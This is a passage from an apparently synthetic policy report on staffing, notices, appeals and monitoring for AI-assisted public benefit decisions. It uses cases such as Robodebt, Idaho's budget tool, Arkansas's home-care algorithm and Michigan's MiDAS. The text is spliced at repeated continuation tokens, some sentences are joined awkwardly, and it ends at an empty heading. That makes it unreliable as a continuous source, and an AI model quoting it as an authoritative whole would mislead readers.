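| Paid participation | Fees for 15 recipients at six four-hour meetings, at $50 an hour | $18,000 a year, plus childcare and interpreters |
| Translation | Notices, screens and chatbot answers in each language | Recurs whenever the wording changes |
| Appeals | Preparing and hearing 100 cases a month at six hours each | 600 hours a month |
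| Fallback capacity | People who can decide cases if the AI stops | 20,000 hours for one month |
| Shutdown | Moving the data and reviewing six months of past adverse decisions | 16,000 hours for the reviews alone |

Fallback and shutdown are the largest items, and an agency can easily leave them out because it may never need them. If the software failed, the 26 reviewers could decide about 6,240 cases a month by hand, less than a sixth of the caseload. The agency can prepare without keeping 167 people on standby, but it needs employees in other jobs who still know the rules, money for overtime, and a plan for keeping existing benefits going in the meantime.

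Real budgets usually show the price of the software. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Nevada has spent about $1 million on SAS software that scores SNAP cases for risk of error. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology, and Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce errors. None of these figures shows how much the state will spend checking the results. Amsterdam's figures for Smart Check are a little more informative because they include the €35,000 cost of an outside assessment.

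SAS says its system helped Nevada's caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. At that rate, the overpayments found would exceed the purchase price in under eight months. But this comparison leaves out the cost of the caseworkers' time, and the state may not recover every overpayment it finds. Nevada says the system has not caused any wrong denials or delays. An independent check of flagged cases could confirm this.

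The UK regulator's draft assessment of its new guidance has a similar imbalance. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) estimates that reading the guidance will cost each organization £111. It lists supplier checks, fairness testing, record keeping and requests from the public as continuing costs, but doesn't estimate them. This is defensible, because it attributes most of these costs to the legislation rather than the guidance. Yet it repeats the government's estimate that algorithms for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. A minister who saw only these two figures might think that oversight costs almost nothing.

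In the United States, the federal government shares the cost of running SNAP and Medicaid. It pays a larger share for Medicaid, generally 90% of the cost of developing an eligibility system and 75% of the cost of operating it. States can therefore find money to build a system more easily than to maintain it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by funding the software and its oversight in the same budget line, so that an agency could not buy one without the other.

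### How H.R. 1 rewards haste

H.R. 1, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, shifts SNAP costs to the states in two ways. It first raises their share of administrative costs, which include staff and software. The federal share fell from 50% to 25% when fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, and states cannot obtain a waiver, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026).

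States must therefore pay 75% of these costs. In the invented agency, the state's share of the cost of 26 reviewers rises from $1.17 million a year to about $1.76 million. The federal government also pays 25% of software costs, including for systems it has already approved, so the law does not favour software directly. But it raises the state's cost for each reviewer by half, which makes a $1 million contract meant to save staff time more attractive.

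The law also makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits for the first time, generally from fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027 (USDA Food and Nutrition Service). Each state's share depends on its payment error rate, which adds together overpayments and underpayments. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025 (USDA, 2026). Brookings used the 2025 rates to estimate what states might owe.

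| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to about 13.3% | 15% | 13 |
| Above about 13.3% | Delayed | 6, plus the District of Columbia |

Small changes in the error rate can be very expensive. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* puts the state's possible bill at $300 million and its 2025 error rate at 9.89%. If $300 million represents a 10% share, a rise of 0.11 percentage points, to 10%, would add $150 million. The federal government calculates the rate from a random sample of each state's cases, and *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that chance alone will make states' shares vary considerably from year to year. A state that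 buys a good tool and makes fewer mistakes could therefore still get a larger bill.

The rate ignores wrongful denials, so a state gets no credit when a reviewer reverses one, even though it pays three-quarters of the cost of the reviewer's time. The state may then have to pay part of the household's benefit, and any mistake in the amount could count against it. A state concerned only with its budget would therefore have reviewers spend their time looking for overpayments.

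States are responding quickly to the law's SNAP changes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* counts roughly 100 bills in 35 states in 2026 that responded to them. The Center, which opposes the cost shift, says many of the bills would make it harder for eligible families to get food aid, often with no evidence that they would reduce errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are also spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems. Many states plan to add staff who focus on errors, according to an APHSA survey described in OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026).

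Rushing to launch a tool now makes little sense. A state's first bill will depend on its error rate for fiscal year 2025 or 2026, and both years are over. A tool launched in early 2027 can affect only later bills, so the state has little to lose by testing it first.

Congress may also delay the benefit share until fiscal year 2030. House and Senate agriculture committee leaders released a bipartisan farm bill on 6 December 2026 that would do this, as Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. The bill is not yet law, and The Highland County Press' *New version of farm bill delays Republicans' SNAP changes by two years* says that dozens of Republican lawmakers have rebelled against the concession.

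Supporters of the cost shift think states need the pressure. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, argue that delaying it would let states with high error rates keep charging federal taxpayers for improper benefits. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach*, points out that improper payments affect low-income households most. This is a good point, because an underpaid household has less to eat and an overpaid one may have to pay the money back. But a wrongly denied household is worse off than either, so Congress could strengthen the rule by counting wrongful denials too.

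### Michigan's case-reading tool

Michigan began using an AI tool to check SNAP cases before telling the public much about it. On 17 March 2026, David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told a state Senate subcommittee that staff could review relatively few cases by hand. He said the tool might eventually scan every case before the state paid any money, and would pick out the cases most likely to contain errors.

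The tool, called the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before the state approves a case, Blake reports. It runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. The department says that eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. According to the news site Michigan Advance, applicants are told that the state may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". Most people would not realize from that phrase that AI is involved.

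Knezek told the senators that the department had completed 17,500 of these case reads in three months and called this a "massive improvement". The department also said the tool had found more than $150,000 in potential errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links that sum to about 1,500 reads, or about $100 each, while Blake links it to all 17,500, or less than $9 each.

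The difference matters when staff have to check the results. At the invented agency's pay rates, 20 minutes of a reviewer's time costs about $21. Checking every case would be worthwhile if the average read found $100 in genuine errors, but not if it found $9. Staff might need to check only flagged cases, which would cost much less. To work out the cost, the state would need to know how many cases the tool flags, how many flags are right and how long each one takes to check. Blake reports that officials have not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case.

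The gaps in what people know about the tool are the best evidence that it needs outside scrutiny. On 30 July, in *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, requested the contracts, test results and any application for federal approval. It also asked how the tool performs for people with limited English, how staff review its flags, and whether they can see its reasoning or only its output. The ACLU worries because the state falsely accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud a decade ago and now has a financial reason to err towards denial.

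None of this shows that MiCARA has harmed anyone. Checking a case before payment can spare a household a debt, and the department has kept employees in charge. But a count of cases read doesn't show whether the checks were right. The department could publish the missing figures without revealing any applicant's details.

### What Robodebt saved and what it cost

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how savings from removing human checks can disappear. Before the scheme, a compliance officer would usually investigate if tax records suggested that a recipient had earned more than they reported, and could ask the employer for pay records. The government introduced the new system widely in 2016. It instead sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If they did not, software could spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculate a debt.

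This made recipients do work that staff used to do. Some had to find pay slips from jobs they had left years earlier. Officers had handled about 20,000 such cases a year, and the new system could start that many in a week. The government expected to save more than A$1 billion.

Averaging gave wrong results for people on benefits who worked irregularly. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in six months of full-time work, then claims benefits for the next six months with no earnings. The software averages the income over 26 fortnights, to A$500 each, and so treats the student as having worked while on benefits. An officer with the pay slips would see that the job ended before the claim began.

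In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this and had to repay it. It also paid a settlement of A$112 million for compensation and legal costs, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt claims.

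A rough calculation suggests that human checks would have been cheaper. Four hours of an officer's time for each of the 433,000 people, at A$70 an hour, would have cost about A$121 million. The two settlements come to A$587 million, not counting the refunds or the cost of running and dismantling the scheme.

Staffing was only one of the causes. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law, and senior officials went ahead anyway. Officers told to accept averaged figures would have raised the same unlawful debts, though more slowly. To prevent the harm, officers needed both time to obtain pay records and authority to drop a debt that the records did not support.

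### When there are not enough reviewers

Suppose the invented agency can afford only 15 reviewers instead of 26. They would have 1,800 hours a month for work that takes 3,093. If managers do nothing, the reviewers will probably spend about 10 minutes on each adverse case instead of 20, while the agency still tells the public that a person checks every denial. The agency has at least five better options, but each has a drawback.

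A workload cap protects the time for each case. With reviews kept at 20 minutes, the 15 reviewers can check the sample of approvals and about 4,120 adverse recommendations a month. The other 3,880 have to wait, which is the main objection to a cap. Federal rules generally give states 30 days to decide a SNAP application, and an eligible family has no food aid while it waits. A cap is still useful because managers can see a growing queue but may not notice rushed reviews. The cap should come with a rule for what happens when the queue gets too long.

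A slower rollout avoids creating the queue. The agency could start with offices that handle 58% of its cases, which is as many as 15 reviewers can oversee, and use the remaining offices as a comparison group. However, the agency would have to keep enough staff to decide the other 42% by hand, so most of the expected savings would arrive later. People served by those offices may also wait longer than people elsewhere. This option works only if the agency has not already cut the staff who would decide those cases.

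Narrower use means dropping some of the AI's tasks, which saves the most staff time when those tasks create work, as fraud flags do. If investigators spend three hours on each of 500 flags a month, switching off the flags frees 1,500 hours a month, more than enough to cover the shortage if those investigators can review cases instead. Dropping recommendations saves much less time, because staff then have to make those decisions themselves. But a state that switches off its fraud flags may miss overpayments that raise its error rate, and H.R. 1 has made a higher error rate expensive. The state could keep the most accurate flags and drop the rest.

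Reviewing only adverse decisions is simple and protects the people with the most to lose. But stopping the approval checks would save only 427 hours, so the agency would still need 22 reviewers. It would also stop finding errors in the amounts it pays approved households, which affect 320 households a month in the earlier example. Checking 2% of approvals instead of 10% would save most of the 427 hours and still give the agency some chance of noticing a widespread fault.

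The fifth option is to presume people are eligible when the agency cannot review their cases in time, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest. SNAP already does something similar for households with almost no money, which can receive benefits within seven days, before the agency has verified most of their details. Hospitals can also enrol people in Medicaid temporarily while the state considers a full application.

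The objection to presumed eligibility is its cost. If the agency paid the average benefit of $341 to all 3,880 households in the queue, it would spend about $1.3 million a month. In the example, the AI is right about 95% of these households, so most of the money would go to households that do not qualify. The 11 missing reviewers would cost about $82,500 a month. An agency should therefore never adopt presumed eligibility as a cheap substitute for staff, and a state that had to pay for it would quickly fund the reviewers instead. At present, though, the federal government pays for SNAP benefits, so part of the cost would fall on the federal budget, which would weaken the state's incentive to hire.

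Presumed eligibility makes more sense for people who already receive a benefit and have returned their renewal forms on time. The agency could continue their payments for up to two months while it reviews their cases, if the law allows this and protects them from having to repay the money. Without that protection, a family could end up in debt because the agency had too few staff.

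## Notices and appeals

If a reviewer misses an error, the household has to find it. In the United States, the Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that a person already receives as a kind of property. An agency must therefore tell recipients what it plans to do and why, and let them contest the decision in front of a person.

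### What due process requires

The leading case is *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1970. New York City let people on welfare object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting. The city had to give detailed reasons and let recipients speak, present evidence and question witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial and rely only on the rules and the evidence from the hearing. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the city did not have to provide one.

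In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court let the government end disability benefits before holding a full hearing. To decide what procedures are required, courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. When an agency uses AI, the risk of a mistake depends on error rates that many agencies have never measured. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to find out whether a person or the software is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit.

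Federal rules add protections in particular programmes. A Medicaid recipient who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect can generally keep existing services until the decision. A SNAP household that appeals in time can usually keep its food aid, but only until its current certification period ends. Either may have to repay the extra benefits if the appeal fails, which may discourage some people from appealing. Someone whose first application is refused can also appeal but has no existing benefits to keep in the meantime.

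### Idaho's budget tool

In 2011, Idaho cut the Medicaid budgets of some adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community instead of in institutions. They sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

Each year, an assessor interviewed the recipient and ticked boxes on a six-page form, and software assigned a dollar amount to each answer. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other answers. People could have checked the spreadsheet formula, but the state at first refused to disclose it, calling the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

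The state's notice gave the new budget and a general description of the tool, but not the reason the budget had changed. The state said recipients could find the reason by comparing the attached spreadsheet with the previous year's. Judge Lynn Winmill tried this for a plaintiff whose budget had fallen by $8,668 and could not find it (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2012).

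The state also objected to the cost of explanations, saying it would need two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor said that listing and explaining the changes would take 30 minutes or less per person. Winmill rejected the notice and said it had to cover changes in the recipient's circumstances as well as changes the state had made for everyone. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2015.

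Winmill then examined the tool. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the state started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build the tool, because so many had errors or missing data. One record listed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave too little to up to 10% or 15% of people, but the state had never checked the actual number.

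Appeals could not make up for this. A programme manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and the state did not explain refusals. A hearing officer could uphold a decision or send it back, but could not change the budget. The state also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher held the copyright, even though a difference of a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

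Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, and ordered the state to produce four plans: to improve and regularly test the tool, to define "health and safety", to let recipients use the scoring material on appeal, and to make sure each person had a suitable representative before the state confirmed a cut.

Under the settlement of the KW lawsuit, Idaho now pays trained helpers to assist recipients with appeals and keeps each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

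The state has had much less success replacing the tool. It chose another assessment with help from a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers, but apparently nobody asked whether recipients could see the user's manual, and the publisher later refused to let them. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), the US District Court for the District of Idaho denied the state's request to withhold the manual, because without it the assessment would remain "a black box" to someone appealing. The publisher stopped working with Idaho.

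In March 2025, Judge Winmill held the state in civil contempt for failing to introduce a new tool by June 2022, while accepting that it had made serious efforts. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill admitted that federal courts "aren't at their best" supervising such settlements. By January 2026, the state was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The state might have avoided much of this trouble if it had sought the disclosure terms described above before choosing a tool.

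### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set how many hours of home care Medicaid would pay for. The state then began setting the hours with an algorithm, which sorted disabled and older people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to an assessment. Most could get fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

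The state reduced the hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, among others. In 2016, federal judge D. P. Marshall ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of its new way of setting hours. Their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas said in *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) that the ruling would help more than 7,000 people.

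Better notices would have left the algorithm in place. In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court, arguing that the agency had withheld the algorithm from the public when it made the rule. They said their hours of help had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half.

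In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred Arkansas from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. A week later, he had to order the state to stop again, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). But the state could not simply go back to relying on nurses' judgment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal Medicaid official told the state the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

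The agency issued an emergency rule, and the lower court held the agency in contempt. The state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019 (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019, Justia). Justice Womack dismissed the remaining appeal as moot because the agency had by then adopted a new rule and the lower court had lifted its ban.

The recipients stopped the algorithm, but the court decided the state case based on how the agency had adopted it. An agency could follow every procedural step, including inviting public comment, and still adopt a formula that gives people too little care. The Idaho ruling offers stronger protection because the court also looked at how the state had built and tested its tool.

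### Why most errors never reach a hearing

The people in these cases at least knew that a formula had cut their care. Someone whose notice says only that her income is too high may not know that software read her pay slips, and so have no reason to ask whether it misread them. Even if she suspects a mistake, an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have", in words from the *Goldberg* opinion.

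When a lawyer asked an Idaho programme manager how the state made sure that people without help could appeal, the manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The court found that 859 people in the programme had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A service coordinator told the court that helping with an appeal meant hours of gathering documents and finding witnesses, followed by a hearing of two to four hours. The state did not specifically pay coordinators for this work at the time.

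National figures on how many people appeal decisions made with AI, and how many of them win, are hard to find. Before Idaho abolished its reconsideration process, in which a person reviewed the tool's figure, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. Most families who objected in the Dutch childcare sample described earlier also succeeded. These rates do not show how often the original decisions were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to challenge a decision.

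A low success rate can be just as misleading. Suppose 100 households in the earlier food-aid example appeal and 20 win. The agency could say that hearing officers upheld 80% of the decisions they examined, but appeals would have corrected only 20 of the 300 wrong decisions that reviewers missed.

The faulty SNAP notices mentioned earlier make this worse. Ho and colleagues argue that benefits systems cannot depend on a few plaintiffs to secure due process for everyone else.

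People who appeal may still get little human oversight, because the hearing officer may lack the power to change the result, as in Idaho. An officer may also defer to a score because it looks scientific, or because the agency has no written standard apart from the tool.

### What a usable notice contains

A usable notice states the facts the agency relied on, the rule it applied and the part AI played. It also explains how to correct an error and how to reach a person. The mother in the previous food-aid example, whose teenage son works in a shop, might receive this notice from the first office:

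> We have denied your application for food assistance because your household income exceeds the limit (reason code 214). Our system reached this result using information on file and applicable regulations. You may request a fair hearing within 90 days.

Nothing here would lead her to the mistake. A better notice might read:

A useful denial notice shows the applicant how the agency reached its decision and how to challenge it. For example, a notice might explain that the agency denied food assistance to a household of three because it counted their income as $3,086 a month, above the limit of $2,900. The notice lists the amounts counted: $2,666 from the applicant's job ($1,240 every two weeks, converted to a monthly amount) and $420 from their son's job. It explains that, under 7 CFR 273.9, the agency should not count the son's pay if he is under 18, goes to school and lives with the applicant.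 It asks the applicant to tell the agency if this describes their son, because the decision may be wrong. It also discloses that a computer program read the pay slips, added the amounts and recommended a denial without checking whether the son is in school, and that an employee, J. Morris, made the final decision. The applicant can call J. Morris to correct a mistake without sending the pay slips again, and can see everything the agency used, including the program's result, for free. They can also ask for a hearing by March 14, even if they have already called, and someone who did not work on the case will decide. The notice includes phone numbers for J. Morris and for free legal help.

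The second notice is still wrong about her eligibility, but she can now correct the error with one phone call. The agency can write this notice without knowing that the son is at school, because its software can add the "check this" paragraph whenever it has counted wages from someone under 18.

A notice of a cut to an existing benefit also needs to include the old and new amounts, the reason for the difference, and the deadline for appealing if the recipient wants to keep her current benefit during the appeal. It should include whether she might have to repay what she receives during that time. If the state has changed its formula, the notice should include that too, or she may spend weeks trying to prove that her health has not improved.

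Adding information to a notice does not always make it clearer. Idaho attached spreadsheets and a long cover sheet to its notices, and a federal judge still could not find the reason for a cut in benefits. The agency should put the reason first and supply the technical records on request. It can test a draft by deliberately including one wrong fact, giving the draft to 20 recipients, and counting how many find the mistake and know whom to call. The test should include people with limited English and people who have trouble reading.

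### What a hearing officer needs to decide afresh

In January 2024, officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates met at a workshop to discuss how people can challenge automated government decisions. The organizers' paper, *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), says agencies must design for such challenges from the start, including when they decide whether to use the technology at all. It also recommends that agencies tell the public before adopting a system, and tell each person if automation played a part in their case. These recommendations are expert advice rather than findings from a trial, but several would have helped in Idaho.

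The most useful rule is that an automated system must never replace the criteria in the law. If the law provides medically necessary care, recipients must be able to present relevant facts that the software ignored. Suppose a man needs 50 minutes of help to wash and dress each morning, 40 minutes at each of three meals, and 30 minutes at bedtime. That comes to more than 23 hours a week, but the software puts him in a group that gets 18. A hearing officer who can only check whether the assessor ticked the right boxes will uphold the 18 hours, but one who applies the legal standard can consider whether the other five are medically necessary.

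The federal government's objection to nurses' discretion in Arkansas is partly valid for hearing officers too. If each officer uses their own judgement, two people with the same needs may get different hours of care. A written standard makes this less likely, and published decisions can help officers apply it consistently. The agency can still use the software's figure as a starting point, as long as the officer can depart from it and give reasons.

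Landau and colleagues also want agencies to be able to reproduce any decision when someone challenges it, with the same inputs giving the same output. This requires the case logs described earlier and a copy of the software version used. A reproduced result can still be wrong, because faulty software can repeat its mistake. But the officer can ask the agency to correct one disputed fact and run the case again. If the recipient's budget rises by $6,000, both sides know how much that fact matters. Some generative AI gives different answers to the same question, so the officer may have to rely on the logged output instead of a new run.

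The hearing officer and the recipient both need the original documents, the completed assessment and any instructions the assessor followed, and the recipient needs them early enough to prepare. The agency should send someone who can explain the result, and the recipient should be able to question that person and the assessor. Landau and colleagues say that contractors should not be able to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. If a publisher has a legitimate copyright concern, the agency can limit copying and further use, as the Idaho court suggested, without withholding the evidence from the recipient.

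The organizers also recommend training appeal judges on the risks of automated systems. A judge should know, for example, that a 97% confidence score may describe how clearly the software read a pay slip, not whether the denial was lawful. To decide the case independently, she could hear the evidence and reach a provisional view before looking at the software's recommendation.

An appeal helps little if the hearing officer cannot order a different outcome. She needs the power to restore a benefit, change an amount and set a deadline for payment. She should also not discuss the case privately with the agency. The Idaho plaintiffs complained about such contacts, and the court treated the matter as settled only after a state official declared that there would be none about pending appeals.

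### Finding others affected by the same fault

When someone wins an appeal, the agency should check whether the same fault could have affected anyone else. A lost letter may be a one-off error, but a missing rule about students' earnings will affect every household with a working teenager. The agency should do the same when it corrects a mistake before the hearing. Otherwise, it may settle the clearest cases one at a time and never look for the cause.

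In the mother's case, quality-control staff would first find out when the fault began and which software versions had it. They would then search for every household the agency had refused, cut off or underpaid after counting wages from someone under 18. Until the vendor fixed the fault, new cases of this kind would go to an employee without the AI's recommendation.

Suppose the search finds 140 households and each takes 20 minutes to check, or about 47 hours in total. Some of the teenagers will have left school, so the agency cannot reverse all 140 decisions automatically. Staff should start with information already on file and phone the family if something is missing, so that nobody loses benefits again because of an unanswered letter. Where the decision was wrong, the agency should restore the benefit and pay what it owes without requiring a separate appeal. Delay can reduce the amount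 a household recovers, because federal rules generally limit restored food aid to the 12 months before the household asked for it or the agency learned of the loss.

The Idaho and Arkansas cases show how much it matters whom a court order covers. After the Idaho court extended its order from the original plaintiffs to everyone in the programme, the order restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. In Arkansas, the temporary order that the state Supreme Court upheld in November 2017 protected the hours of only the seven people who had sued, in a programme that served about 8,800.

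Without waiting for a class action, an agency could require a written report within 30 days of each successful appeal, stating what caused the error, how many other cases staff checked for it, and how many they corrected. Someone outside the project team should approve any conclusion that the error was a one-off, because the people who chose the software have a reason to hope it was.

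## Monitoring the whole system and stopping it

An agency that looks for similar cases only after a successful appeal will find a repeated fault late, if at all. Case review does not solve this, because each reviewer sees one file at a time. Suppose the software wrongly counts teenagers' wages in 140 households, and 26 reviewers share the files. Each reviewer gets about five of those files, scattered among hundreds of others. A reviewer who knows the rule corrects her five, but the other households depend on her colleagues, and the software makes the same mistake the next month.

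Reviewers can do even less if the agency has told them to apply the faulty rule themselves. This happened at Michigan's unemployment agency, which later reversed about 44,000 findings of fraud.

### How MiDAS found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could accuse someone of fraud, decide the case and collect the money without an employee opening the file. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules, called logic trees, which the agency supplied and FAST Enterprises coded.

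The software checked for differences between what claimants and employers reported. People claimed benefits by the week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. According to another opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt later did with a year's income. Someone who truthfully reported weeks without earnings could therefore seem to be hiding income.

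MiDAS then sent a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used paper. The system found that anyone who missed the deadline had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the person denied intending to mislead. The system usually made these decisions at night. The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and could take tax refunds and wages.

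Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

Employees took part in some cases and could carry out any step except generating the questionnaire. But they used the same logic trees, so a missing reply led to a finding of fraud whether an employee or the computer made the decision. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommended decision. But CSG also wanted a manager to approve any departure from the recommendation, and the idea of spreading wages had come from CSG. An examiner following CSG's advice would probably have approved many of the same accusations.

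### What the agency found when it looked again

In 2016, the agency re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. It upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). This figure came from the agency's own review, although the Daily Press article cited earlier credits it to the state auditor. The auditor had separately found that computer determinations of fraud were affirmed in only 8% of appeals.

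The agency eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud penalty from the period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

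A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. In most of these cases, the agency decided it had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud. The reversal still removed the penalty, which was usually much larger than the debt.

The investigators may have prevented some false accusations, although the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways. Even so, the agency later reversed about 9,900 findings that had gone through an investigator. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the 6,872 reversed findings with some staff involvement, or nearly 5,000, to averaged wages. An investigator who followed the agency's policy would have got every one of these wrong. Only someone with authority over the policy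 could end the averaging, which the US Department of Labor eventually disallowed.

### How long correction took

There were early warnings. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Government Technology found records showing that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions.

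Stopping the automatic decisions in August 2015 did not correct the earlier ones. The governor's office argued that state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old, but US Representative Sander Levin said the Department of Labor disagreed, according to Michigan Public (2016). WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (2016) reported that the federal government could withhold $100 million if the state refused to re-examine the cases. The agency first reviewed the cases decided by computer alone. In January 2017, after Levin had raised concerns about the cases with staff involvement, it announced a full review of those too. It finished that review in August 2017, two years after the automatic decisions stopped.

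The review led to $20.8 million in refunds. In January 2024, a court also approved a $20 million class action settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared it. The refunds and settlement total about $41 million, well below the $75 million in liability mentioned earlier, so the higher estimate presumably includes other costs. The state also signed a ten-year contract worth more than $78 million for a new computer system, though it might have needed one anyway.

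### Who should look for repeated faults

A small monitoring team should do this work, with quality-control staff who can decide cases, an analyst who can search the logs, and someone who reads appeal decisions. It should report to a senior official who is responsible for neither the AI project nor its promised savings. The growth of Michigan's penalty fund was a warning sign, but it was also useful to the state, whose legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

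The team also needs a lawyer from outside the programme to check that the policy behind the software is lawful. Quality-control staff who accepted wage averaging as a valid rule would have marked thousands of false accusations as correct.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate combines errors that reviewers caught with correct outputs that they rejected. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override. Then:

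override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The errors that get past reviewers are *e* × (1 − *d*) of all reviewed cases. Two offices can have almost the same override rate and very different results:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (*e*) | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 60% | 30% |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden (*f*) | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 3.9% |
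| Errors that pass, as a share of cases | 2% | 7% |
| Errors that pass, out of 8,000 cases | 160 | 560 |

The same thing can happen in one office over time. If the software gets worse while tired reviewers catch fewer errors, the override rate may barely change.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate if overrides suddenly drop. That is sensible, but a drop could mean either that the vendor has fixed a fault or that reviewers have stopped checking. The EDPS mentions an audit of a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence risk, which found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. If *f* is 1%, the tool could be wrong 4% of the time, with officers catching every error, or it could equally be wrong 20% of the time, with officers catching about a fifth of the errors.

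### Measuring the detection rate with planted errors

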